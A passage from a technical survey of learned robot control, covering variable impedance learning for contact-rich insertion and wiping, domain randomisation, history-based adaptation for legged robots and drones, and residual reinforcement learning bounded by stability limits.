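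Impedance control applies the PD law to the hand instead of a joint:

force = K × (target position − position) + D × (target velocity − velocity)

K is the stiffness, D is the damping, and the controller converts the resulting force into joint torques. Once the hand is at rest against a rigid surface, only the stiffness term remains. A 5 mm position error then produces 1 N of force at a stiffness of 200 N/m and 10 N at 2,000 N/m. The simulated pegs in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, by Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), break at 10 N.

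The damping has to change with the stiffness. For a hand that moves like a 2 kg mass, critical damping in free air at stiffness K is 2√(K × 2), or 40 N·s/m at the lower stiffness of 200 N/m and about 126 N·s/m at the higher one. A hard surface acts as a second spring. If its stiffness is 20,000 N/m, a hand with the lower stiffness and its 40 N·s/m damping has a damping ratio of only about 0.1 during contact, so it tends to bounce.

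### Why one stiffness is not enough

Suppose a plug needs a push of 10 newtons to slide into its socket, and the hand's target is 5 mm beyond the point where the plug sticks. With a stiffness of 200 N/m, the hand pushes with only 1 newton, too little to move the plug. At 2,000 N/m it pushes with the required 10 newtons, but if it is equally stiff sideways, a 2 mm alignment error presses the plug against the socket wall with 4 newtons. Friction at the wall then resists the insertion, and the plug can tilt and wedge. To avoid this, the hand needs to be stiff in the direction of insertion but soft sideways.

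*Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, by Geiger, Asfour and colleagues (2025), shows how much success with one fixed impedance depends on the peg's shape. A KUKA arm inserted a cylindrical peg in every trial, a square peg in 13% of trials and a star-shaped peg in none.

In wiping and polishing, the robot's hand should be stiff along the surface, so that it keeps moving against friction, and soft when pressing into it, so that a bump or a tilted board doesn't cause a large force. *Imp-ACT* (Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between speed and force when a real Franka arm wiped a whiteboard with the same stiffness in every direction. At 1,000 N/m, the arm took 16.9 seconds and its peak force averaged 94 newtons. At 200 N/m, the peak fell to 45 newtons, but the job took 25.6 seconds.

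The best stiffness also changes as the task proceeds. The hand should be stiff before contact so that it moves accurately. It should yield at first touch, when any misalignment produces force, and stiffen again for the final push.

### Stiffness as an action

Reinforcement learning of impedance predates deep networks in robotics. In *Variable Impedance Control*, Buchli, Theodorou and colleagues (2010) used PI² (policy improvement with path integrals) to learn a path for the hand together with a schedule of gains along it. PI² tries random variations of both and averages them, giving more weight to those that perform better. In a longer article, Buchli, Stulp and colleagues (2011) reported results on simulated and real robots, including tasks that require contact.

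Unlike a schedule, a policy can respond to a part that is tighter than expected, if it reads the contact force and chooses a new stiffness at every step. Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) described this approach for deep reinforcement learning in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (VICES). At each step, the policy outputs a change in the hand's target and the gains for reaching it.

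In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) use this idea to push a peg into a slanted hole. Their policy outputs eight numbers 60 times a second. Six shift and rotate the target from a preprogrammed path, by at most 0.5 mm and 0.75 degrees per axis. The seventh is the requested gain, and the eighth sets the speed of advance, from half to one and a half times normal. The controller clips the requested gain to the range permitted for the task and limits how fast it can change, because raising the stiffness of a stretched virtual spring adds energy to the loop. It then calculates the damping needed for a damping ratio of 1, so the policy never chooses damping separately.

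### Trading force against progress

A reward for depth alone would teach the robot to ram the peg home. He and Deng measure progress with a score Φ, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines alignment and depth. At each step the policy earns 5 times the increase in Φ and pays 1 − Φ for being unfinished. It also pays a force penalty:

100 × ((force − 0.9 × limit) / limit)², whenever the force exceeds 90% of the limit

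With a limit of 8 newtons, the penalty starts at 7.2 newtons and reaches 1 per step at 8 newtons and 4 per step at 8.8 newtons. Pressing exactly at the limit therefore reduces the reward per step as much as not having started the insertion. Other terms penalise advancing too fast as the force approaches the limit and requesting gains outside the permitted range.

The policy also takes the force limit as an input. He and Deng vary this limit between 6.5 and 9 newtons during training so that an engineer can later specify a different one without retraining. Brown and colleagues instead build their limit into the task. A force above the threshold breaks the peg and ends the episode, so the policy loses any further reward. Neither method guarantees that a robot will stay within the limit, so the robot still needs hard limits on force and speed outside the policy.

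Penalising force can also backfire. In *Learning Adaptive Force Control for Contact-Rich Sample Scraping with Heterogeneous Materials*, a 2026 study of laboratory robots, an explicit force penalty taught the policy to push and pull repeatedly. This worked in simulation but failed on the physical robot, where static friction that the simulator had left out stopped the motion. The researchers replaced the penalty with a reward for material removed per unit of force, and the policy learned to keep steady contact. (That policy commands forces directly and doesn't adjust stiffness.)

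### What the insertion study found

He and Deng ran all their experiments in simulation, with a model of a Franka Research 3 arm. The arm had to insert a peg 30 mm into a hole that was tilted by 17 degrees and lined with a springy sleeve. They trained the policy five times with PPO and tested it across three force limits, three permitted gain ranges and four levels of friction that the policy couldn't observe directly.

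The policy completed 85.8% of insertions without ever exceeding the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with its gain fixed at the middle of the permitted range. When insertions that exceeded the limit are also counted, the rates were 96.5% and 69.7%. The average peak force differed much less, at 6.69 newtons for the policy and 7.14 for the fixed controller.

On the hardest conditions, with tight force limits and high friction, the full policy led the fixed controller by 53 percentage points (72.3% to 19.3%). The policy could change its gain, but it also made learned corrections to position and speed that the fixed controller lacked. To separate these effects, He and Deng kept the trained policy but held its gain at the middle of the range. This reduced the lead by about 14 points, so most of the lead came from the learned corrections.

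Even those 14 points don't require a learned gain. When the researchers replaced every requested gain with 1,550 and let the controller clip it to the permitted range, performance fell only slightly, and none of the differences was statistically significant. That rule amounts to a gain schedule with three values (1,500, 1,550 and 1,600). The permitted ranges were also narrow (1,400 to 1,500, 1,500 to 1,600 and 1,600 to 1,700), so the gain could vary by only about 7% within a task. The controller multiplies these numbers by the arm's inertia, so for a 2 kg hand the full span would be 2,800 to 3,400 N/m. The study is therefore a weak test of changing stiffness.

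The policy responded to the force limit, mainly by changing its speed. At the tightest training limit, 6.5 newtons, it succeeded in 36.9% of trials, compared with 3.1% for a version that didn't receive the limit as an input. This response comes partly from the reward, which sets a higher target speed when the limit is higher.

He and Deng then changed the conditions without retraining. The table gives the percentage of insertions completed within the force limit.

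| Change | Learned policy | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Friction below the training range | 100 | 100 |
| Friction above the training range | 14.9 | 0 |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8 | 34.6 |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5 | 0.7 |
| Fixture position varied twice as much | 84.6 | 32.6 |
| Noisy sensors | 94.4 | 34.6 |
| Most demanding changes combined | 0 | 0 |

The policy tolerated a moved fixture and a softer contact well. It failed in most trials when the contact was stickier or stiffer, and those are the changes most likely to damage a part. It responded to high friction by slowing down instead of pushing harder, which stopped working beyond the training range. The simulator always gave the policy the fixture's true position, so the fixture result shows only that the policy can handle a moved part when the robot knows the part's new position.

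### When the hole is not where the robot expects it

Brown and colleagues tested how policies handle misjudged positions in more than 1,600 insertions by a real Franka FR3 arm. They compared a policy that only moved the target, a VICES policy that also chose the gains, and a hybrid policy that chose between controlling position and controlling force in each direction. Under force control, the command is proportional to the difference between the desired and measured force, so the robot can maintain a light push without knowing exactly where the surface is.

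In simulation, with typical errors of about 1 mm in the hole's position, learned gains made no difference to the success rate, which was 95.4% with fixed gains and 95.2% with VICES. On the real robot, with errors of up to 7.5 mm for a hole 8 mm wide, the fixed-gain policy succeeded in 33% of trials and the hybrid policy in 68%. VICES did about as well as the hybrid policy. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run would perform.

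However, the hybrid policy used up to about 30% less force on average than VICES, which also had substantially higher peak forces than any other method. This may be because, under the impedance law, force is stiffness times position error. A robot that has misjudged the hole's position has also misjudged that error, so choosing the stiffness gives it only loose control of the force.

A policy can also regulate force by moving the target without changing the stiffness. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, pulling the target back from 5 mm beyond the surface to 0.5 mm reduces the push from 10 newtons to 1. The policy in *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) works this way, reading fingertip forces and adjusting the hand's target 15 times a second. It never chooses a stiffness, but the researchers varied the stiffness randomly during training so that the policy would cope with different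 values.

On a real Franka arm with a clearance of 0.02 mm, it inserted round and hexagonal pegs in all 20 trials of each shape, triangular pegs in 17 and L-shaped pegs in 18. A version without force readings succeeded in 15 round, 10 hexagonal, 14 triangular and 6 L-shaped trials. When the hole position given to the robot was off by up to 3 mm, force readings raised the number of successful hexagonal insertions from 31 to 38 out of 45 and lowered the average peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 newtons.

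The policies also worked on parts that differed from those used in training, though less reliably when the shape changed. In simulation, the success rate was 93.8% on the training parts, 92.4% when only the clearance changed, and 70.6% when the shape changed. On the real robot, one policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95% of trials across eight new insertion tasks. Robustness to changed parts therefore doesn't require learned stiffness, although Ma and colleagues' experiments don't show whether adding it would help.

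Stiffness still affects the contact force between the policy's decisions. At 15 decisions a second, a target advancing at 50 mm per second moves 3.3 mm between decisions. If the peg has just hit the rim, that movement adds 6.7 N at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, but 0.67 N at 200 N/m, before the policy can react. A builder who leaves stiffness out of the policy should therefore choose a low stiffness or a slow approach.

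### Learning the impedance of a flying arm

A drone that presses a tool against a wall has no fixed base to push from, and its controller may have little information about the wall. *Contact-model-free optimal impedance control of aerial manipulators* (Ye, 2026) addresses this with a learner that works during the task without a model of the contact. The learner's only two actions are the stiffness and damping perpendicular to the surface. A separate proof shows that limited friction forces can cause only limited deviations in motion along the surface.

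Integral reinforcement learning is an actor-critic method that uses measured motion in place of the missing model. It corrects the critic using the cost accumulated over a short interval instead of a single step. The method is off-policy, so the measurements can come from a different controller than the one it is improving. The actor outputs the stiffness and damping values, so an engineer can read them directly.

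Ye tested the method only in simulation, so there is no evidence yet from a real drone. The simulated surface followed the Hunt–Crossley model, in which contact force rises nonlinearly with depth and damping also depends on depth. The learned controller tracked the desired force closely across a family of such surfaces. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard optimal controller, had errors orders of magnitude larger, but it was at a disadvantage because it assumed linear contact. The result supports learning when the contact model is badly wrong, but a comparison with a well-tuned fixed-impedance controller would be more informative.

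### Learning stiffness from demonstrations

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations instead of maximising a reward, can now vary stiffness too. The method by Geiger and colleagues learned from 1.6 hours of demonstrations in which a person guided the robot remotely. From the measured motion and forces, its network estimates where the hand would settle if nothing were pushing on it. The controller uses this estimate to reduce stiffness in the directions that matter less to the task. The robot inserted the round, square and star-shaped pegs in every trial, although the demonstrations contained no peg insertion.

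Zanetti and colleagues combined demonstrations with a hand-designed rule. While an operator guided the arm, the rule raised the stiffness along the direction of motion when the hand lagged too far behind its target and lowered it as the contact force dropped. The policy then learned to predict this stiffness together with the motion. In wiping, the policy succeeded in all 25 trials. Its average peak force was 43 newtons, slightly below the soft controller's, and it finished five seconds sooner. In plug insertion, it succeeded in 19 of 25 trials, only one more than the stiff controller, but the average sideways force fell from 11.9 to 4.4 newtons.

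Even these forces may be too high for some workplaces. *Compliance for Free* (2026), another study of learning impedance from remote guidance, assumes that any wiping run exceeding 40 newtons would trigger a protective stop.

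## Policies that infer changed dynamics from recent motion

A policy can adapt while its weights and gains stay fixed, as long as its inputs include the robot's recent motion. Two robots with the same position and speed can then get different commands if their recent motions differed. All the learning happens beforehand in simulation, on many versions of the robot.

### Randomised training and its compromise

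Domain randomisation supplies those versions by drawing new values for the robot's physical properties at the start of each simulated run, and sometimes partway through. A policy that scores well therefore can't depend on any one value being right.

The designer chooses the range from which each of the robot's properties is drawn. For a 12 kg four-legged robot, *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) drew payloads from 0 to 6 kg, friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5 and motor strengths within 10% of nominal, and made the variations harsher as training progressed. Drawing each property separately can produce robots that nobody would build, such as a 5 kg drone with arms 3 cm long. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) therefore drew a size first, cubed it to get a mass between 20 g and 5 kg, and derived the arm length and inertia from ratios typical of real drones. They meant to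 vary the ratio of mass to size uniformly by up to 10% either way, but accidentally used a normal distribution. It fitted their real drones better than the uniform one would have, though the real drones still varied about three times as much.

Training ranges can be too narrow or too wide. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems in simulation with a 19 kg two-legged robot. One policy, trained with payloads up to 3 kg and friction no lower than 0.4, completed only 3% of its ten-second walking commands with a 15 kg load and 54% on a floor with a friction of 0.25. A second policy trained with payloads up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05, which covered both tests. It learned to shuffle on its knees in a deep crouch. The crouch kept the robot stable, but the policy scored zero because the task was to walk upright and Dai and colleagues counted crouching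 as a failure.

The crouch is a compromise between robots that the policy can't tell apart. A memoryless policy receives only the current state, and Eschmann and colleagues explain that some states are critical for a weak drone but harmless for an agile one. In those states, the policy has to choose the action that saves the weak drone, even when it is flying the agile one. The example joint with gains of 100 and 40 was sluggish when empty for the same reason.

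Sometimes no compromise exists at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example in which the state is a single number x:

next x = a × x + u

Here u is the command, and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, x grows by 10% at each step, and in the second case it also flips sign. A memoryless linear controller, u = k × x, turns the multiplier into a + k, which has to lie between −1 and 1. That requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first case and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no k works for both. But one step of memory is enough:

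u = −0.21 × previous x

If x keeps its sign from step to step, this command opposes the current x. If x flips sign, the previous value has the opposite sign, so the command pushes the other way, as the second system requires. The controller thus treats the two systems differently using one fixed number, and in both cases x eventually shrinks by about 15% per step.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar and colleagues built a walking policy that infers changed dynamics from recent motion. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains two networks in two phases.

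In the first phase, the policy gets the answer for free, because the simulator holds the true conditions. These are 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the terrain under the feet. A small network called an encoder compresses them into a vector z of eight numbers. The base policy reads z along with the robot's state and previous action, and outputs target joint positions for PD loops with fixed gains:

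z = encoder(true conditions)

action = policy(state, previous action, z)

PPO trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to contain whatever about the conditions is useful for walking.

A real robot has no access to the true conditions, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of motion. It can do this because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the load, the floor and the motors. The simulator can still calculate the correct z, so the module is trained by supervised learning to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and z.

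While the adaptation module trains, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are random at first. The robot therefore stumbles often, and the module learns from this stumbling. If the module trained only on recordings of a policy with accurate information, it would learn only from good walking and would not have learned to handle slips on a real floor. On the real robot, the policy issues commands 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate ten times a second.

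The network estimates eight abstract numbers, the vector z, because z only has to lead to the right action. The simulator could also teach it to estimate mass and friction, but two physical properties can have the same effect on the motion, and then no network can tell them apart. In the simulated comparison, a version that estimated the physical properties succeeded in 56.5% of episodes, fewer than a policy that didn't adapt at all.

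That non-adaptive policy, trained with plain domain randomisation, had a success rate of 62.4%, compared with 73.5% for RMA and 76.2% for a policy that received the true z. Knowing the conditions thus raised success by about 14 percentage points, and inferring them from half a second of motion raised it by 11. The test was demanding because the conditions changed about once a second on average, but its ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges (payloads went up to 7 kg instead of 6).

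On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues left out the plain randomised policy to avoid damaging the hardware. They compared RMA with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA minus its adaptation module, and RMA did best overall. But removing the module weakens the base policy, which learned to rely on z. In simulation, this version succeeded in only 52.1% of episodes, ten percentage points below the plain randomised policy, so it is a poor substitute for that policy in the hardware comparison. With RMA, the robot carried up to 12 kg, which is its own weight and twice the heaviest training payload. It also crossed oily plastic with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. In one of those runs, parts of the estimate of z shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the floor remained slippery.

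### When the estimate is wrong

Two-legged robots tolerate less error than four-legged ones. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, applied the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, and found that the estimates were not accurate enough. The simulator described the conditions with 147 numbers, and about two seconds of motion did not contain enough information to recover even the eight-number summary of them accurately.

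The base policy had only received exact values, so it treated every estimate as exact. In the example joint, an inertia estimate of 4 would trigger the full response for a loaded joint, even if the estimator often outputs 4 when the joint is empty. A policy that trains on estimates can learn how much to rely on them.

The 2022 method, A-RMA, therefore adds a third training phase in simulation. It freezes the adaptation module and continues training the base policy with PPO, using the module's estimates in place of the true z. In runs of at most 20 seconds, the average time before a fall rose from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, close to the 14.2 seconds of a policy given the true conditions. The joints also moved more smoothly, with about a third of the jerk, while the error in following speed commands stayed the same. Each of these averages covers only ten runs. When the researchers froze the estimate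 after the first time step, the robot fell after 7.1 seconds on average, so the estimate has to keep updating.

In a second, more accurate simulator, Kumar and colleagues compared A-RMA with a policy trained with plain randomisation. On ordinary ground, both followed all 147 speed commands, with forward-speed errors of 0.085 metres per second for A-RMA and 0.087 for the plain policy. On slippery ground, the plain policy lost its balance once friction dropped below 0.3, the lowest value in training, while RMA and A-RMA still walked at 0.2. The real Cassie then towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg and walked over wet plastic and foam, but no other controller was tried in these tests.

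### RAPTOR: one small network for ten drones

Unlike RMA, which adapts one robot to different conditions, RAPTOR adapts one policy to different robots. Eschmann and colleagues designed it to fly almost any quadrotor without anyone measuring or retuning the drone first. They initially tried to train a policy with memory directly by reinforcement learning across many simulated drones, but saw no sign that it would converge, so they divided the problem.

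First, SAC trained a separate teacher policy for each of 1,000 sampled simulated quadrotors. A teacher doesn't need memory because it flies only one drone. It also receives everything the simulator can supply, including motor speeds and outside forces. Each teacher took 31 minutes to train on one processor core, and one laptop trained all 1,000 in about 34 hours.

Then they trained one student to imitate all the teachers. The student flies a simulated drone, without any information about which one it is. At every step, the training program asks that drone's teacher what it would have commanded in the same situation, and adjusts the student to reduce

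(student's command − teacher's command)²

averaged over all the drones. The teachers fly during the first ten of 1,000 training rounds. After that the student flies, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes.

The student learns to identify the drone because doing so reduces its squared error, even though the procedure has no explicit identification step. To minimise that error, the student must output the average of the teachers' commands over all the drones that could have produced the motion so far. Suppose there are two equally likely drones, one that hovers at 40% motor power and one that hovers at 60%. The best first command is 50%, which makes the light drone rise and the heavy one sink. This motion reveals which drone is flying, and from then on the best command is the one that drone's teacher would give.

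The finished student has only 2,084 parameters. It takes in 22 numbers (position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and its own last command) and outputs four motor commands, with no PD loop underneath. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit, a network layer that carries 16 numbers from each step to the next and learns which to overwrite. Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from these 16 numbers with an R² of 0.95. This shows that the memory contains the ratio, but not how the policy uses it.

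The policy flew ten real quadrotors, from a 32 g toy-sized craft to one that weighed 2.4 kg with its payload. The drones differed in motor type (brushed or brushless), blades per propeller (two to four) and flight software (four kinds), and one had a flexible frame. On a figure-eight lasting 5.5 seconds, the average position error ranged from 17 to 29 cm. On the Crazyflie, the small drone from the M-GAPS experiments, it was 19 cm, only slightly worse than the 17 cm achieved by a policy trained specifically for that model.

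The disturbance tests were harsher. The researchers hit a hovering drone from below hard enough to tilt it past 90 degrees, and it recovered after losing some height. When they rested a tool on top of a flying drone, the drone returned to its original height, though a PID controller would also achieve this by correcting for accumulated error. A drone could still follow a path with up to three of its two-blade propellers replaced by three-blade ones, even though every training drone had four identical propellers. When a person flew a drone by hand to 4.5 metres per second and then switched on the policy with its memory blank, the policy brought the drone to a hover. Outdoors, the policy coped with wind gusting to 10 metres per second. Training sequences had lasted only five seconds, but the drones flew until their batteries ran out.

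Most of these tests are demonstrations that don't report success rates. Eschmann and colleagues compared their policy with policies trained for a single drone. They didn't compare it with a memoryless policy trained on the same thousand drones, so the results don't isolate the benefit of memory. The results still leave little doubt that one fixed network can fly very different drones.

Some of the small drones slowly bobbed up and down. Their velocity readings came directly from an external camera system and arrived late. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy appears to infer a drone's thrust from how its velocity changes after each command, so a late reading pairs the command with the wrong change. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists correct time alignment as a requirement for this kind of inference.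 Adding recent accelerometer readings to the velocity signal greatly reduced the bobbing.

The other clear failure occurred in a simulator whose default drone has a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, while the training drones' ratios went no higher than 5. The policy kept the drone stable and followed fast paths, but with a large height error. When the researchers limited the drone's thrust to a ratio of 5, the policy tracked the paths very well. Limiting a machine to the range used in training can be easier than retraining the policy.

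*LocoFormer* (2025) applies a similar idea to ground robots, with one policy that uses a long history to control various real legged and wheeled robots.

### History against plain randomisation on real humanoids

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances*, made the hardware comparison that the RMA study left out. Their system, Any2Track, makes a Unitree G1 humanoid imitate human movements. They first trained a tracking policy without randomised dynamics and froze it, then trained extra layers that adjust its actions using a summary of the last 79 steps. They trained the summary so that a second network could predict the robot's next 20 states from it, which is only possible if the summary captures how the robot currently responds to commands. Unlike RMA, this method does not need the true conditions as a training target.

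The table gives the average position error of the robot's body parts, in millimetres, over five movements. The plain policy was trained with PPO and domain randomisation and received no history as input.

| Condition | Plain randomisation | Any2Track |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 29.4 | 17.4 |
| Boards, foam and fabric underfoot | 37.2 | 18.3 |
| Rope tied to the back | 39.8 | 19.2 |
| 5 kg on the back | 37.5 | 23.2 |

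Any2Track had lower error than the plain policy in every condition, but it already led by 12 mm without any disturbance. The error that each disturbance added is therefore a better measure of adaptation. Uneven ground added 7.8 mm to the plain policy's error and 1.0 mm to Any2Track's, and the rope added 10.5 and 1.8 mm. The 5 kg weight, the clearest change in the robot's own dynamics, added 8.1 and 5.9 mm, a much smaller difference.

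The two policies differed in training as well as in their use of history, because Any2Track's base policy had learned to track without randomisation. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues help separate the effects of these differences. When mass, balance and joint friction changed, the plain policy succeeded in 73.6% of trials, RMA in 77.8% and Any2Track in 80.6%. A version of Any2Track that received the history but skipped the prediction training succeeded in only 70.4%. Supplying the history is therefore not enough, because the network must also be trained to extract the dynamics from it.

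A history of recent motion can help a policy for reasons unrelated to changed dynamics. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) simulated the same humanoid without disturbances. When they removed a ten-step (0.2-second) history from a policy, errors in the body's position and orientation rose by 38% to 50%. Doubling the history to 20 steps made some errors slightly smaller and others slightly larger. The policy has no direct measurement of the body's travelling speed or height, and recent motion probably helps it estimate them. This may explain part of the advantage that any policy with history has over a memoryless one.

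Dai and colleagues also tested RMA on their simulated two-legged robot, using the wide ranges that had made the memoryless policy crouch. The RMA policy completed 70% of its commands with the 15 kg load and 95% on the slippery floor, though the result with the load varied greatly between training runs. Using recent motion reduced the compromise, but the policy was still more cautious than one trained for the specific condition. On the real robot, Dai and colleagues compared only the narrow-range policy, which failed every trial, with one retrained on data from that robot.

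In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed-weight policy with 0.6 seconds of history on hardware. One humanoid had to walk up and down a slope, and another had to drag a 6 kg laundry basket. The policy failed all five trials of each task. Their own policy, which also uses history, succeeded in 20% of trials with its weights fixed. After a weight update based on two minutes of motion from the robot, it succeeded in 80% of the slope trials and 100% of the basket trials. Xie and colleagues argue that a fixed policy can only use responses it learned in simulation, however well it infers the change in dynamics.

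### What recent motion does not reveal

The edge of the training range does not reliably predict where such a policy will fail. The four-legged robot carried twice its heaviest training payload, and the drone with far too much thrust stayed in the air at the wrong height. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, a humanoid trained with up to 6 kg of extra mass had to carry 20 kg, and with its policy's weights fixed, it lasted for only 43% of the commanded steps on average. A fixed policy produces a command in all of these cases, and nothing in the command shows that the conditions are unfamiliar.

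Inference can also fail within the range, when the robot's motion doesn't depend on the property that has changed. For example, friction affects whether a foot slides, which happens only when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the downward force. With the full weight of a 19 kg robot on one foot, the foot slides at about 47 newtons if the coefficient is 0.25 and at about 166 newtons if it is 0.89. A step that pushes sideways with 40 newtons therefore produces the same motion on both floors. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, a conventional fitting method given about 30 minutes of recorded motion estimated the coefficient at 0.89 when it was 0.25, and the policy trained on that estimate failed every command. In RMA's oil test, the estimate changed only after the robot had started slipping.

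Similarly, a motor that has lost half its maximum torque behaves normally until a task needs more than the remaining half. A robot could look for such changes on purpose. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) trains a policy to choose motions that reveal the robot's own properties, and recovers many of them accurately on four types of robot. But a robot has to slip to detect a slippery floor, so the builder has to decide when and where it can safely do so.

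Finally, two different causes can produce the same history. If the example joint accelerates only a quarter as much as expected, its inertia may have risen from 1 to 4, or its motor may be delivering only a quarter of the torque. Raising the gains to 400 and 80 restores the joint's response to commands in both cases, but not its response to an external torque. A steady 10 newton-metres deflects the joint with higher inertia by 0.025 radians and the joint with the weak motor by 0.1, because the latter's real stiffness is still 100. When two causes require different commands and the history can't distinguish them, a student trained like RAPTOR's will output something in between, which may suit neither.

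Such a policy may also mistake a change in its target's motion for a change in the robot. RAPTOR's policy receives position and velocity relative to a target. If the target suddenly speeds up, the relative velocity jumps, and the history looks like that of a drone with impossibly strong motors. Eschmann and colleagues reduced this problem by having the drones follow smoothly moving targets in half of the training runs. Sudden changes in the target's motion remained very rare in training, so anyone using such a policy should smooth the commands it receives.

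Giving a policy a property that can be measured or looked up is safer than having the policy infer it. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compares the two options for four-legged robots with different bodies. A policy that inferred the robot's body from its motion learned to walk, but its reward levelled off below that of a policy that also received a physical description. For the example joint, a force sensor at the wrist could distinguish a heavy load from a weak motor before the arm moved.

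## Pairing a learned policy with a conventional controller

A robot can combine a learned policy with conventional control. The policy can add a correction to the conventional controller's command, or it can choose targets for a conventional feedback loop to track. The policy can also stay fixed after training while an adaptive layer from control theory corrects how the robot carries out the policy's commands. These arrangements keep different parts of the system fixed, so they offer different guarantees and cope with different changes.

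### A bounded correction to a conventional command

Researchers call this arrangement residual reinforcement learning. Its basic formula is

command = conventional command + clip(learned correction, −c, c)

where clip cuts off anything beyond the limit c. The learner doesn't have to discover the whole task, because the conventional controller already does part of it. If the correction is zero, the robot behaves as it did before.

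Suppose a network may add up to 5 newton-metres to the torque of the example joint, which has an inertia of 1 and gains of 100 and 20. A steady correction at the limit pushes the joint 5/100 = 0.05 radians (about three degrees) off target. Because the joint is critically damped, no other pattern of corrections within the limit can push it further if it starts at rest on its target, even if the network outputs nonsense. With the load attached and the same gains, however, the joint swings, and a network that pushed in time with the swing could move it 0.07 radians. These limits on movement depend on the feedback loop being stable. If a delay has already made the loop unstable, limiting the correction doesn't make it safe.

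The limit does not ensure that the correction helps, either, since a badly trained network can push 5 newton-metres the wrong way indefinitely. It also caps the benefit, because the perfect correction for the loaded joint at rest is 300 times the position error, which reaches 5 newton-metres at an error of only one degree. At larger errors, the correction is too small.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, derived the limit from a stability analysis. The conventional part of their controller for a six-joint arm combines model predictive control, which uses a model to plan torques over a short horizon, with a disturbance observer. The observer calculates the torque that the model would need to produce the measured motion and subtracts the torque that the controller had commanded. The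 difference is an estimate of everything the model leaves out, such as friction or an unknown payload. The observer has to smooth this estimate because it is noisy, and the smoothing removes most of what changes faster than about 1.8 hertz. The policy learns to estimate the remainder:

torque = predictive controller's torque − observer's estimate − learned estimate of the remainder

The limit on the learned term varies with the robot's state. It is derived from input-to-state stability, which keeps the error within an envelope whose size depends on the size of the disturbance. With the limit in place, the error stays inside a certified envelope for any policy output. The certificate relies on the conventional controller's proof of stability, so it holds only where that proof does.

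Kim and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and ran it on the real arm without further training. It reduced tracking error by 27.8%, and by 38.0% when the base vibrated, which had never happened in training. The policy's input includes the observer's estimate, which followed different trends in simulation and on the real arm even with the same added weight and movement. The team therefore fitted the simulated arm's physical parameters to recorded motion before training.

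The correction can apply to movements instead of torques. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (Liu, Patamia and colleagues, 2026), a conventional controller pushes a book into a gap on a shelf, moving forward only while the book is well aligned. The policy adjusts each step and decides when to let go. In simulation, with 3 mm of clearance, the conventional controller succeeded in 27.1% of trials and the combination in 93.3%. A policy trained without the conventional controller never succeeded in any of three training runs.

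Liu and colleagues then tried the conventional controller and the combination once each from 30 starting conditions on a real xArm7. The conventional controller succeeded 8 times and the combination 19 times. The combination succeeded in 13 conditions where the conventional controller failed, and the reverse happened in 2. Part of the improvement may come from the release decision, because the conventional controller could stall at the mouth of the shelf without letting go. In simulation, the policy's success rate fell in very tight gaps, to 54% with 2 mm of clearance and 9% with 1 mm.

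The limit here applies to each step, so it caps the speed of a wrong correction but not the total distance. With a full sideways step of 1 mm and 20 steps a second, a faulty policy could command the book to move 20 mm sideways in one second. Capping the distance also requires a limit on the total departure from the conventional path.

The base controller can also be a learned policy. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) adds an online correction to a frozen reinforcement learning policy, and a gate adjusts the correction's size and direction according to how well the robot is performing. A frozen network seldom comes with a proof of stability, so limiting the correction usually keeps the robot close to behaviour that has been checked only by testing.

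### A policy that sets targets for a fixed loop

Many walking and manipulation policies send joint targets, perhaps 50 times a second, to PD loops with fixed gains. The loops keep responding between the policy's decisions, and an engineer can test them without the policy. However, stable PD loops don't guarantee a stable robot, because the policy also reacts to the robot's motion and so closes a second feedback loop around them.

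In the April 2026 study *Tune to Learn*, Bronars and colleagues retuned reinforcement learning for each gain setting, mostly by changing how the policy's outputs translated into targets. The policies then succeeded at least 99% of the time on seven tasks at all four extremes of the gain range. No setting made training consistently faster.

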